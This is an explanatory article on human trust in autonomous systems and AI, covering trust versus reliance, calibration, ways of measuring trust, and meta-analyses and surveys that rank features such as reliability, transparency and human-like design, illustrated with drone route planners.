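# Which software features raise user trust in autonomous systems, and how developers should prioritise them

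## Trust, reliance and calibration

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Examples include drones that plan their own routes, cars that keep their own lane, AI agents that work through a list of office tasks and, with less autonomy, decision aids that recommend a diagnosis. Most work with people. An operator approves the drone's route, a driver watches the road, and a doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. Engineers call this human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task and each depends on what the other does. People cannot check everything the system does without losing most of the benefit of using it, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Developers can influence that decision through features, meaning anything in the software's interface or behaviour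 that they can build or change, such as its error rate, explanations, stop button and voice.

Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in automation since the 1980s. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), early researchers worried both about operators who followed computer advice even when it was plainly wrong and about operators who ignored control systems they should have heeded. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, describes examples of both. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.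 A feature that simply raises trust might have helped in the paper mills, but it would have made things worse on the ship.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the field uses Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A person does not need to trust a calculator if they already know the answer, or a drone if they would lose nothing in a crash.

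Lee and See call trust an attitude, and they borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose an operator believes that her route planner kept its drones out of bad weather last month. She therefore feels she can count on it, which is trust. She intends to use its route today, and then she presses "accept", which is reliance. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an output, delegating a task or leaving the system unwatched. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition comes from the study of organisations, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many questionnaires mix attitudes and intentions, so two studies that both report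 "trust" may have measured different things.

Trustworthiness is how well a system performs and keeps to its purpose, regardless of what users believe. If a planner's routes are right nine times in ten, a video of a crash may lower users' trust in it but does not change how trustworthy it is.

Lee and See identify three grounds for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record and predictability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. For the drone operator, performance is the planner's success rate, process is how it weighs wind against battery charge, and purpose is that it was designed for parcel flights over suburbs, not for search and rescue in the mountains. People can trust automation on one ground before they have much evidence on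 another. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See report, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it on that basis before they had seen much of its record. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is more robust when it rests on several grounds than on one.

Purpose is the basis of trust that is hardest to apply to machines. Between people, it means loyalty or goodwill, which software lacks. Lee and See answer that automation reflects its designers' intentions, although users may attribute motives to the machine itself, especially when it talks.

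### Relying without trusting

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define "misuse" as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" as the neglect or underuse of automation that could help. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people left supervising it. In a single decision, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

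Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault detector catches 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, the detector produces about 50 false alarms for every real fault, and an operator could reasonably learn to ignore it.

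Too much or too little trust only partly explains why people misuse or disuse automation. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on and users' confidence in their own skill also affect the decision. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, think it highly likely that people can distrust a system and still rely on it, for instance when they are busy or poorly trained. An operator supervising twelve drones may consider the route planner mediocre but accept its routes because she has no time to draw her own. Monitoring experiments are consistent with this. People whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures, while people with several other tasks missed many. The result held when researchers repeated the work with experienced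 pilots and infrequent faults.

A user can also trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. Users also compare the system with themselves. Lee and See report that operators lean toward manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low. In one study, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, even though the aid was built on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

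Reliance also affects trust. Someone who never switches on an automatic pump controller doesn't see how it performs, so early distrust can persist. Lee and See think this loop may explain why two people who start with slightly different opinions can end up with one leaving everything to the machine and the other doing everything by hand.

### Calibrated trust and selective reliance

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, both overall and from case to case. Overall, trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See describe the case-by-case match using resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a function or a moment. A user whose trust is highly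 specific might trust the planner's battery estimates but doubt its wind forecasts, and doubt those forecasts more once fog comes in.

An invented example shows why the overall match is not enough. Two users work with a drone route planner that makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 90 | 81 (90%) | 81 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) |
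| All recommendations accepted, of 100 | 89 | 83 |
| Right ones accepted plus wrong ones rejected, of 100 | 83 | 89 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 10 points | 70 points |

Two users, A and B, may both rate their trust in the planner at six on a scale from one to seven, a reasonable rating for a planner that is right nine times in ten. But A accepts wrong routes almost as often as right ones, while B rejects most of the wrong ones. Selective reliance means following the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure of it is the acceptance rate for right routes minus the acceptance rate for wrong routes, which is 10 percentage points for A and 70 for B.

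Cruder measures make A look better calibrated than A is. A's overall acceptance rate of 89% nearly matches the planner's 90% reliability, while B's 83% looks like mild distrust. Counting correct decisions is safer but can still mislead. A user who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would handle 90 correctly, one more than B. B is the better supervisor of the two only if flying a bad route is somewhat worse than turning down a good one, which is usually true for drones.

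Some real users behave like User A. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, gave participants AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants followed the advice slightly more often when it came with explanations, which is enough to raise that rate when most advice is right. The effect of explanations on how often they followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

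*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises the same distinction. It splits the loss from poor reliance into loss from following the AI at the wrong overall rate and loss from failing to tell when to follow it. A user who accepts too many recommendations may need only a reminder to be careful. User A already accepts them at about the right rate, so A needs information that differs between good and bad routes.

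"Calibration" also has a statistical meaning, which concerns the system's stated confidence rather than the user's attitude. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the predictions it marks as 90% likely turn out right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can be calibrated across a broad group of cases but not within finer groups. The route planner could print "90%" beside all hundred routes and be calibrated overall, but this would not help users find the ten bad ones.

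### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Kohn and colleagues found sixteen kinds in use. The most cited established scale, a checklist by Jian and colleagues, has twelve items on matters such as the system's reliability, integrity and deceptiveness. Researchers even more often write their own scale, frequently a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. Questionnaires are easy to run and let researchers ask about the attitude itself. But they interrupt the task or depend on memory afterwards, the Jian checklist tends to draw overly positive answers, and custom scales are hard to compare. A general trust score also averages over cases, so it cannot distinguish user A from user B.

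The answers also don't predict behaviour especially well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' self-rated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was .425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Other studies report wider gaps. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one in which participants answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

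An alternative is to record what people do. Acceptance rates count how often users follow a recommendation, and override rates count how often they reject it or take back control. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two finer measures. Switch fraction is how often people drop their own first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move toward the AI's answer, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If an operator first estimates a flight at 40 minutes, sees the planner's figure of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5.

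None of these counts alone shows whether following the advice was a good idea. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, makes the same criticism of agreement and switching rates. The first remedy is to score right and wrong advice separately, as in the table above. Even then, user A might have chosen all 81 correctly accepted routes without the planner, in which case the acceptances show agreement but not reliance.

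In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) address this by comparing what people decide before and after they see the advice. They measure how often people switch when they start out wrong and the advice is right, and how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. A user can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this two-step procedure. One drawback is that operators at work rarely write down their own answer first, and having to do so probably makes people think harder than they otherwise would. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

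Behaviour also doesn't show why an operator relies on a system. Operators may accept a plan because they trust the planner or because they are overloaded, and the log entry is the same either way. Kohn and colleagues therefore advise researchers to pair behavioural measures with a questionnaire.

Researchers can also measure how often people check on a system. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 participants imagined that they were on a four-week safari and had left their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between a safari trip with no phone and a dull drive to a village where they could call to check on the cat. The robot worked almost without fault until the fourth week, when it failed three days running, and the imaginary cat died for participants who went on safari on those days. By the time the robot failed, trust had risen and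 participants were calling less often to check.

The experiment detected behaviour that an acceptance rate would miss, because the robot made no recommendation to accept or reject. Still, a fall in checking does not by itself prove that anyone misjudged the robot. Checking takes time and effort, and a person who weighs these sensibly against a small chance of failure will sometimes skip a check when the robot fails. Kohn and colleagues add that operators with too little to do may check because they are bored. Eye trackers measure checking in finer detail, on the assumption that people look less at what they trust. Heart rate and skin conductance have a weaker record, and Kohn and colleagues advise against using them as a main measure.

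### Effect sizes, and what counts as a feature

Researchers compare features across studies using effect sizes, which are standard measures of how strongly two things are related. A correlation (r) measures the straight-line relation between two quantities on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relation. A standardised difference (d) is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so d = 0.5 means that users with a feature scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than users without it. Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in an outcome that a feature accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors in the experiment. Because the scales differ, 0.2 on one is not equivalent to 0.2 on another. A feature can also have a large effect on trust ratings but no effect on selective reliance,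 as it would if it turned every user into user A.

Many of the things that correlate with trust are traits of the user or circumstances rather than software features. People differ in their propensity to trust, a fairly stable disposition that matters most before they have any experience with the system and less as they gain it. People who trust readily are not necessarily gullible. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for people who scored low. Relevant circumstances include workload, time pressure and how serious a mistake would be. A drone company can screen its operators, train them or give each of them fewer drones, and any of these may do more good than a new display.

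Something can be treated as a software feature if developers could change it by shipping a new version. Error rate, a confidence figure beside each route, an undo button and a synthetic voice all meet this test, but an operator's age and the weather do not. Some factors, such as an operator's workload, are only partly features. Developers cannot give her more hours in the shift, but they can cut the number of screens she has to read before she rejects a route.

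## What pooled studies and user surveys rank highest

Since 2011, several teams have used meta-analysis to rank features by how strongly they are associated with user trust. Their rankings disagree, partly because the teams measured different outcomes and partly because some entries rest on a handful of studies. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect every experiment or survey that meets their criteria, convert the results to one kind of effect size and average them, usually giving larger samples more weight. With enough studies of each feature, these averages should produce a ranking that developers could use to decide what to work on first.

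### Robots and automation

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) made one of the first attempts to pool studies of people's trust in robots, in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They gathered 29 papers published between 1996 and 2010. Ten reported usable correlations, and eleven reported usable experiments. The team sorted the possible influences on trust into those belonging to the robot, the person and the environment (the team and the task). They divided the robot's influences into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as its personality, how close it stands and how human it looks.

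Performance correlated with trust at r = 0.34, compared with 0.11 for environmental factors, 0.09 for human factors and 0.03 for attributes. Hancock and colleagues treat 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large, so only performance had a correlation above medium.

Performance also had the largest effect in the experiments, with d = 0.71. If the two groups are equally large, that is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33, which is close to the result of the other analysis. For attributes, the experiments gave d = 0.47, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, which is far above the 0.03 in the other analysis. One possible reason is that people who are shown two different-looking robots in a single short session have little else to judge by.

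The 0.34 deserves less confidence than its frequent use as a headline figure suggests. It comes from five studies with 607 participants in total, and the experimental figure comes from only two studies. Results also varied widely across the five studies, and chance differences between samples account for only about 3% of that variation. A drone team therefore can't assume that reliability will matter to its own operators about as much as the average suggests. Hancock and colleagues also left out decision aids, and almost all the studies they pooled measured trust by asking people once, after a particular interaction.

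Still, the result fits soldiers' experience with SWORD, a combat-support robot deployed to Iraq in 2007. Although the robot was fully operational, Hancock and colleagues report that soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covers automation of all kinds, with 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Factors belonging to the automation correlated with trust at 0.41, and factors belonging to the person at 0.16. In the group comparisons, however, the effects were almost equal, at 0.53 for the automation and 0.49 for the person (d, corrected for small samples). The 2011 experiments had put the effect of human factors at −0.02, but that figure came from only two studies, one with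 no effect and one with a large negative effect. Human factors probably seemed unimportant because they had been studied so little.

These categories are too broad to show developers what to build. "Automation-related" can include both the error rate and the look of the screen, so a correlation of 0.41 does not show which of them to fix. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which updated the 2011 analysis, confirmed the three categories and identified more individual factors with statistically significant effects. A significant effect is one that chance alone would rarely produce. With enough participants, even a tiny effect can be significant, so the longer list of factors does not show which ones matter most.

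*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, pooled robot studies published between 2011 and mid-2020. It grouped them by what participants risked: relying on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, playing a money game with it, or standing near a large, heavy one. Studies in the first group, which varied the robot's performance, were the most likely to show gains in trust. However, while a model that treated each group as a separate predictor was significant, one that compared the groups with each other was not. The results are therefore good evidence that better performance raises trust, but much weaker evidence that it does so more than anything else.

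### Trust in AI

Performance no longer clearly ranks first when the pooled studies cover chatbots and algorithms as well as robots. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* combines data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body or character. Reliability predicted trust, but so did human-like design and other factors unrelated to how well the AI performs. According to the paper, the findings should help designers build systems that elicit "higher or lower levels of trust, as they require." A developer could therefore raise trust without improving the system, which is a good reason not to choose features by their trust ranking alone.

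The most detailed figures for individual features come from *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that pools 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. Among the system's features, the quality of the information the AI gives correlated most strongly with trust (0.37), followed by human-like design (0.32), interaction quality (0.31), transparency (0.26) and performance (0.24). These correlations are somewhat larger than the raw ones because Yu corrected them for measurement error.

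Performance ranks last of the five, but this is mostly not a reversal of the 2011 result. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average, runs from 0.18 to 0.30 for performance, 0.21 to 0.31 for transparency and 0.22 to 0.42 for human-like design. They overlap so much that a few more studies could easily change the order. Removing a single outlying study lowers the average for human-like design from 0.32 to 0.28.

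The rankings also depend on how the categories are defined. Yu's "performance" includes how easy the AI is to use and how much people expect it to help them, as well as accuracy and reliability. Users' belief that the AI is able is a separate category, and it correlates with trust at 0.70, the highest figure in the analysis. But thinking a route planner is competent is already close to trusting it, and developers can influence that belief only indirectly, through improvements in accuracy that might produce it. Human-like design has a similar problem, because Yu defines it as the user's perception that the AI has human qualities. A person who simply likes the system may rate it highly for both warmth and trustworthiness on a questionnaire, which would make the two correlate whatever the developers did.

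Correlations also vary more between settings than between features. Yu estimates that 80% of the true correlations for performance lie between −0.09 and 0.56, and for human-like design between 0.00 and 0.64. With ranges this wide, a gap of 0.08 between two averages is a poor guide to what will happen with one product. Two factors that are not features had higher averages than any of the five features: people's general attitude to technology (0.65) and whether people who matter to them think they should use AI (0.57).

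Far fewer studies have looked at the effects of trust. In those that measured performance, Yu found a correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance, so people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. Overreliance could explain this, especially on tasks where the AI was often wrong, but a correlation can't prove it. Either way, a feature's trust ranking is weak evidence of whether it helps people do the job.

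### Acceptance of AI in place of a person

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a very different ranking. They pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants to measure acceptance of AI as a substitute for a human. Each study compared responses to an AI with responses to a human, for instance by asking some people about a diagnosis from an AI and others about the same diagnosis from a doctor. The effect size is the standardised difference (d) between the two sets of responses, with positive values favouring the AI. The overall effect was −0.15, a slight preference for the human.

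Li and colleagues then tested which characteristics of the AI raised or lowered that number. They marked each characteristic as present or absent in each comparison and ran a regression to estimate each one's contribution while holding the others constant. Their full model also held constant the kind of task, the participants and the study's design. A coefficient of +0.475 for capability means the balance shifted toward the AI by nearly half a standard deviation in comparisons where people saw the AI as more capable than humans.

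The table sets these coefficients beside the earlier correlations. The scales differ, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| | Hancock and colleagues: trust in robots (correlation) | Yu: trust in AI (corrected correlation) | Li and colleagues: AI compared with a human (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 | 0.24 | Capability +0.475; reliability −0.078, not significant |
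| Human-like design | 0.03, pooled with other attributes | 0.32 | −0.376 |
| Transparency | No separate figure | 0.26 | How the AI works −0.255, not significant; what data it uses +0.143, borderline |
| Acting rather than advising | No separate figure | No separate figure | −0.335 |

The last column justifies only some of the changes a developer might make after taking it at face value, which are to ignore reliability and explanations, remove the friendly face and stop the system from acting on its own.

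Capability has the largest coefficient and reliability has a negligible one, though the two sound similar. Much of the difference comes from how Li and colleagues coded them. They marked capability as present when people saw the AI as better than humans at the task, so it is hardly surprising that people then preferred the AI. They marked reliability as present when the AI's error was low. A low error rate can make people trust a machine far more than a faulty one, but it gives the machine no advantage over a person thought to be just as dependable. Most trust experiments test whether users trust a reliable planner more than an unreliable one, whereas this analysis tests whether they would choose the planner over a human dispatcher.

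Human-like design is harder to reconcile, because its effect changes sign. Comparing the AI with a human would not explain this by itself, since a face that raises trust in a chatbot without changing trust in the human should move the gap in the chatbot's favour. But the regression compares different studies, and people may trust the human much more in one study than in another. Suppose people always rate a plain chatbot 4.5 out of 7 and the same chatbot with a face 5. Suppose also that plain chatbots appear mostly in forecasting studies, where people rate the human forecaster 5, while chatbots with faces appear mostly in counselling studies, where they rate the human counsellor 6.5. The plain chatbot would then be half a point behind the human, and the chatbot with a face a point and a half behind. Human-like design would seem to lower trust by a full point, although adding it raised trust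 by half a point in every study.

Li and colleagues guard against this by controlling for factors such as whether the task is moral or involves private data, but no set of controls is complete. Human-like design was present in 18 of the 287 comparisons. Its coefficient was −0.150 and not significant when they tested it alone, −0.278 and borderline with the other AI characteristics included, and −0.376 and significant only in the full model. The direction survived their checks, so the negative result may be real. They suggest that an imperfect imitation of a person could draw attention to what isn't human about it. An AI with a face might well be trusted more than one without, even if the face invites an unfavourable comparison with an actual person.

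Process transparency, meaning information on how the AI reaches its outputs, was present in only 7 comparisons and absent from 280. The standard error Li and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from about −0.62 to +0.11, which is consistent with serious harm, no effect or a modest benefit. The effect of transparency is therefore unknown, even though the result is labelled "not significant". The reliability result, with 78 comparisons, is more informative. Its interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.07, so a large advantage over a human is unlikely, at least as these studies presented reliability.

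The finding that people accept an AI less when it acts than when it only advises has much better support. It draws on 153 comparisons in which the AI acted and 134 in which it only advised, and it held in all three versions of the analysis. How much users took part, for example by supplying inputs or adjusting the AI as it worked, made no measurable difference to acceptance (+0.048). People may care more about who makes the final decision than about how much they do along the way, though Li and colleagues did not test that directly.

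Some of the other results are fragile. People seemed to accept AI more when it cost money (+0.368), but only 8 comparisons involved a cost, and the result depended on a few of them. General-purpose AI did better than specialised AI (+0.278), but the difference was significant only in the full model.

### What users say they want

Another way to rank features is to ask users. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* reports interviews with 47 active-duty military students about autonomous systems. The researchers asked mostly open-ended questions and coded the transcripts to find what would lead people to accept and adopt such a system. They found that transparency was more critical than usefulness or ease of use.

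The students had much more in mind than a display. Lisa Matsuyama, the paper's lead author, explains that operators want to understand what a system can do, why they are using it and why anyone needs it. A good briefing could answer most of that, and some of it concerns purpose, one of Lee and See's three grounds for trust. Matsuyama also points out that this information changes how useful and how easy to use the system seems, so the three factors are not really rivals. Reliability was not one of the three, so the interviews can't show that soldiers would prefer a transparent system to a dependable one. The researchers found no significant differences between branches of the military and concluded that the branches agreed, but with only 47 people split among them, a test would miss all but large disagreements.

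Conjoint surveys make respondents choose between whole packages of features, so they have to give something up. People asked about one feature at a time tend to want all of them. In *Reliability, Resilience, and Alerts* (2025), researchers at Colorado State University gave 403 Americans six choices, each between two imaginary self-driving cars. The cars varied in how often the driver had to take over, how many sensors could fail before the car needed repair, what the car did when self-driving failed and how it alerted the driver.

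The researchers infer how important each feature is from the choices people make, without asking them to rate it. They estimate a coefficient for every option, which measures how much that option raises or lowers the chance that people pick a car with it. Their method, LASSO regression, shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero. For each feature, they take the gap between the coefficients of its best and worst options and divide it by the total of the gaps for all four features. The gap for alerts is 1.29 and the total is 1.995, so the share for alerts is 64.7%.

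| Feature | Options | Distance from worst to best | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to the driver | None, visual, audio, both | 1.29 | 64.7% |
| Sensors that may fail before repair | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 0.405 | 20.3% |
| Driver takeovers in five years | 1, 100, 500, 1,000 | 0.300 | 15.0% |
| Behaviour when self-driving fails | Safe stop, visual warning and takeover, vibration and takeover | 0 | 0% |

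These shares depend on which options the researchers offered, so they don't show that alerts matter four times as much as reliability. The worst alert option was no alert at all, which respondents strongly disliked. If every car in the survey had offered some kind of alert, and the distance had dropped to, say, 0.40, alerts would have had a share of about 36%, slightly behind sensor failures. The survey does establish that people won't readily accept a car that fails to warn them, but not that improving a decent alert is worth more than halving the number of takeovers.

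The range for reliability left out the least reliable cars. Its worst option was 1,000 takeovers in five years, or one every 50 miles for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. *Reliability, Resilience, and Alerts* cites an average of one per 359 miles in California's test data for 2019 to 2022, which would give the same driver about 140 in five years. It also cites a study in which rates reached three per mile for some manufacturers. A survey that included a car that unreliable would almost certainly have given reliability a larger share.

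Even second place depends on the method. A separate analysis of the same choices ranked takeovers near the top and both alerts and sensor failures well below, while the LASSO analysis ranked sensor failures above takeovers. The sensor question was also ambiguous. Respondents liked cars that needed repair once 5% of their sensors had failed, which the researchers interpreted as a willingness to accept less backup equipment. But some respondents may have seen it as a stricter maintenance rule, and therefore safer.

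The question about failure behaviour, which scored 0%, offered three options, none of them reckless. Two also involved a warning, so they overlapped with the question about alerts. If one option had been "continues at full speed", the result would surely have been different.

The importance that people state, or reveal in a survey, can also differ from a feature's measured effect for more general reasons. The respondents were choosing a car they would like to have, which is different from trusting it or relying on it. They had not driven any of these cars, so they had to guess how 100 takeovers would feel, whereas "audio and visual" is easy to picture. People may also take a feature for granted until it fails. They may not know what influences them, since the studies of rated and actual reliance showed that people are only moderately good at judging how closely they follow advice. Li and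 colleagues found that acceptance was 0.266 lower in behavioural measures than in attitudes after they held other differences constant, although a simple comparison showed no reliable gap.

Surveys are still useful for finding out what would stop people from trying a system at all. The lack of an alert is clearly one barrier for American drivers, and not knowing the system's purpose seems to be one for military operators.

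### What researchers choose to study

The amount of research on a feature also doesn't necessarily show how much it raises trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025 and sorts them by the design factor each examined. Some studies count under more than one factor.

| Design factor | Studies |
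|---|---|
| Explainability | 20 |
| Human-like design | 5 |
| Displayed confidence | 3 |
| Interface | 2 |
| Errors | 2 |
| Security, transparency, competence, perceived control | 1 each |

Explainability has twenty times as many studies as perceived control, but that isn't evidence that users care less about being able to stop a drone than about reading its explanations. Additional studies can make an estimate more precise without making the effect any larger. In the explainability studies, some explanations raised trust, while others made no difference to it, slowed people down or added to their mental load.

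Part of the imbalance probably comes from how Abramson and colleagues searched. Their search terms for AI systems included "explainable AI", "XAI" and "interpretable AI", which would favour papers on explanations, and they acknowledge that their search leaned toward factors they already knew. They also looked for studies of interaction design, so work on accuracy alone was less likely to be included. Convenience may also contribute to the imbalance, since it is much easier to add a paragraph of explanation to an online experiment than to let hundreds of people interrupt a real vehicle.

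The same 33 studies also measured attitudes more often than behaviour. Of these, 24 measured trust only by asking participants, 7 combined questions with another method, and 2 relied on behaviour alone. Simulations and prototypes were the most common systems, used in 13 studies, and only one study involved an autonomous drone. A drone developer who chooses explanations because they are the best-studied feature would be relying on research done mostly on chatbots, classifiers and mock-ups.

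### Which rankings survive

Performance has the strongest case for a high ranking. It ranked first by both methods in the 2011 robot studies, and in the following decade, studies of performance were the most likely to show gains in trust. Li and colleagues found that being better than a human was the strongest predictor of acceptance. For robots, it is reasonable to rank performance above appearance. For AI in general, the evidence only supports placing it in the leading group, because Yu found similar correlations for several other features.

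Human-like design has no stable rank. Depending on the studies pooled and the comparison made, it has almost no link with trust, a moderate positive link, or a negative effect on acceptance. Transparency has a modest positive link with trust in Yu's data, and military students asked for it, but nobody has shown whether it ranks above or below performance. The evidence that people prefer systems that advise over systems that act comes from a single meta-analysis, though from a large part of its data, split evenly between the two types.

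These meta-analyses have no separate entries for several features that developers can build, such as an undo button, an approval step or a confidence figure beside each route. Their absence should count as missing evidence, not as a low score. All of the rankings were based on trust, acceptance or preference. None pooled selective reliance, so a feature that made people accept every route the planner suggested could rank highest.

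## Reliability, errors and recovery

The pooled studies give the strongest support for giving performance a high priority, but "performance" is too broad a target for a development team. Even reliability, which is only part of it, covers at least four properties. Accuracy is how often the system is right. Consistency is how steady that accuracy is from day to day and across conditions. Predictability is how well users can tell in advance when the system will do well or badly. Safe failure means that a mistake does little damage and is noticed while someone can still act on it.

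An experiment that measured only accuracy would give the same score to three drone route planners that each got nine routes in ten right, even if they failed in different ways. Suppose all of the first planner's bad routes come in fog, while the second's come at random. The first is less consistent, because its accuracy falls sharply when the weather changes, but it is more predictable. An operator who works out the pattern can avoid every bad route by drawing her own on foggy days, but no such rule would help her with the second planner. The third planner might make the drone hover and alert her whenever its wind data is out of date, so that fewer of its bad routes end in a crash.

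### How users learn an error rate

Most users never see a system's error rate, so they estimate it from the outcomes they notice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked this process in 240 American adults. Each participant did ten rounds of three tasks with the same simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

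Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. In their version, a person who believes the AI is right with probability *m* should change that belief by (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*) after outcome number *t*. Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *n* is how firmly the person held the initial belief, expressed as a number of imagined past outcomes. Someone who starts at 80% with *n* = 9 should drop by 8 points after one error, to 72%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far (0.52 of the Bayesian step in the strictest analysis), which would leave the person in this example at about 76%.

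A weakness of the benchmark is that Biswas and colleagues calculated *n* from participants' own guesses about how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. People may overestimate how much one outcome will sway them, in which case their later caution isn't necessarily a mistake.

Participants' beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. If they finished a task rating it 10 points higher, they started the next task rating it 3 to 4 points higher, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, since a system's record on one task is usually some evidence of how well its developers built the rest. But the carryover is a problem for an AI agent that edits text well and books travel badly, because its good edits will make people more willing to let it book their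 travel.

Participants in this experiment learned the truth after every round, which operators at work rarely do. An operator who rejects a route never finds out whether it would have worked. Even an operator who sees every outcome needs a long time to measure rare errors. A planner that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of planning 100 routes without a mistake, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. A clean record over 100 routes is therefore weak evidence of which planner she has, though one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

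A single bad outcome can also lower trust in a system that performs well on average. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust grows as people watch an accurate system, but it drops after a case in which they trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone. Their own errors then tend to be larger on the next case. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an AI's mistake can also harm the user's next decision.

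### Two experiments with drones

In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) asked 32 people to work with a drone swarm under different levels of reliability and transparency. People who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust was based on reliability or transparency. However, higher trust based on reliability was associated with rejecting bad recommendations less often, while higher trust based on transparency was associated with rejecting them more often.

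Reliability seems to have made people more like user A in the earlier example, who accepts nearly everything, and transparency seems to have made them more like user B, who turns down most of the bad routes. These are correlations among 32 people, so they are more useful as a reason to watch for the pattern in a product test than as a measurement of its size. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) note in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that several other studies have also linked reliability without transparency to overreliance.

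Reliability may affect how much people rely on a system without changing how much they trust it. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein and colleagues point out that some experiments confirm that reliability changes reliance by changing trust, while others contradict this. An operator could use a dependable planner more often because she gets better results with it, even if her answers to a trust questionnaire stay the same.

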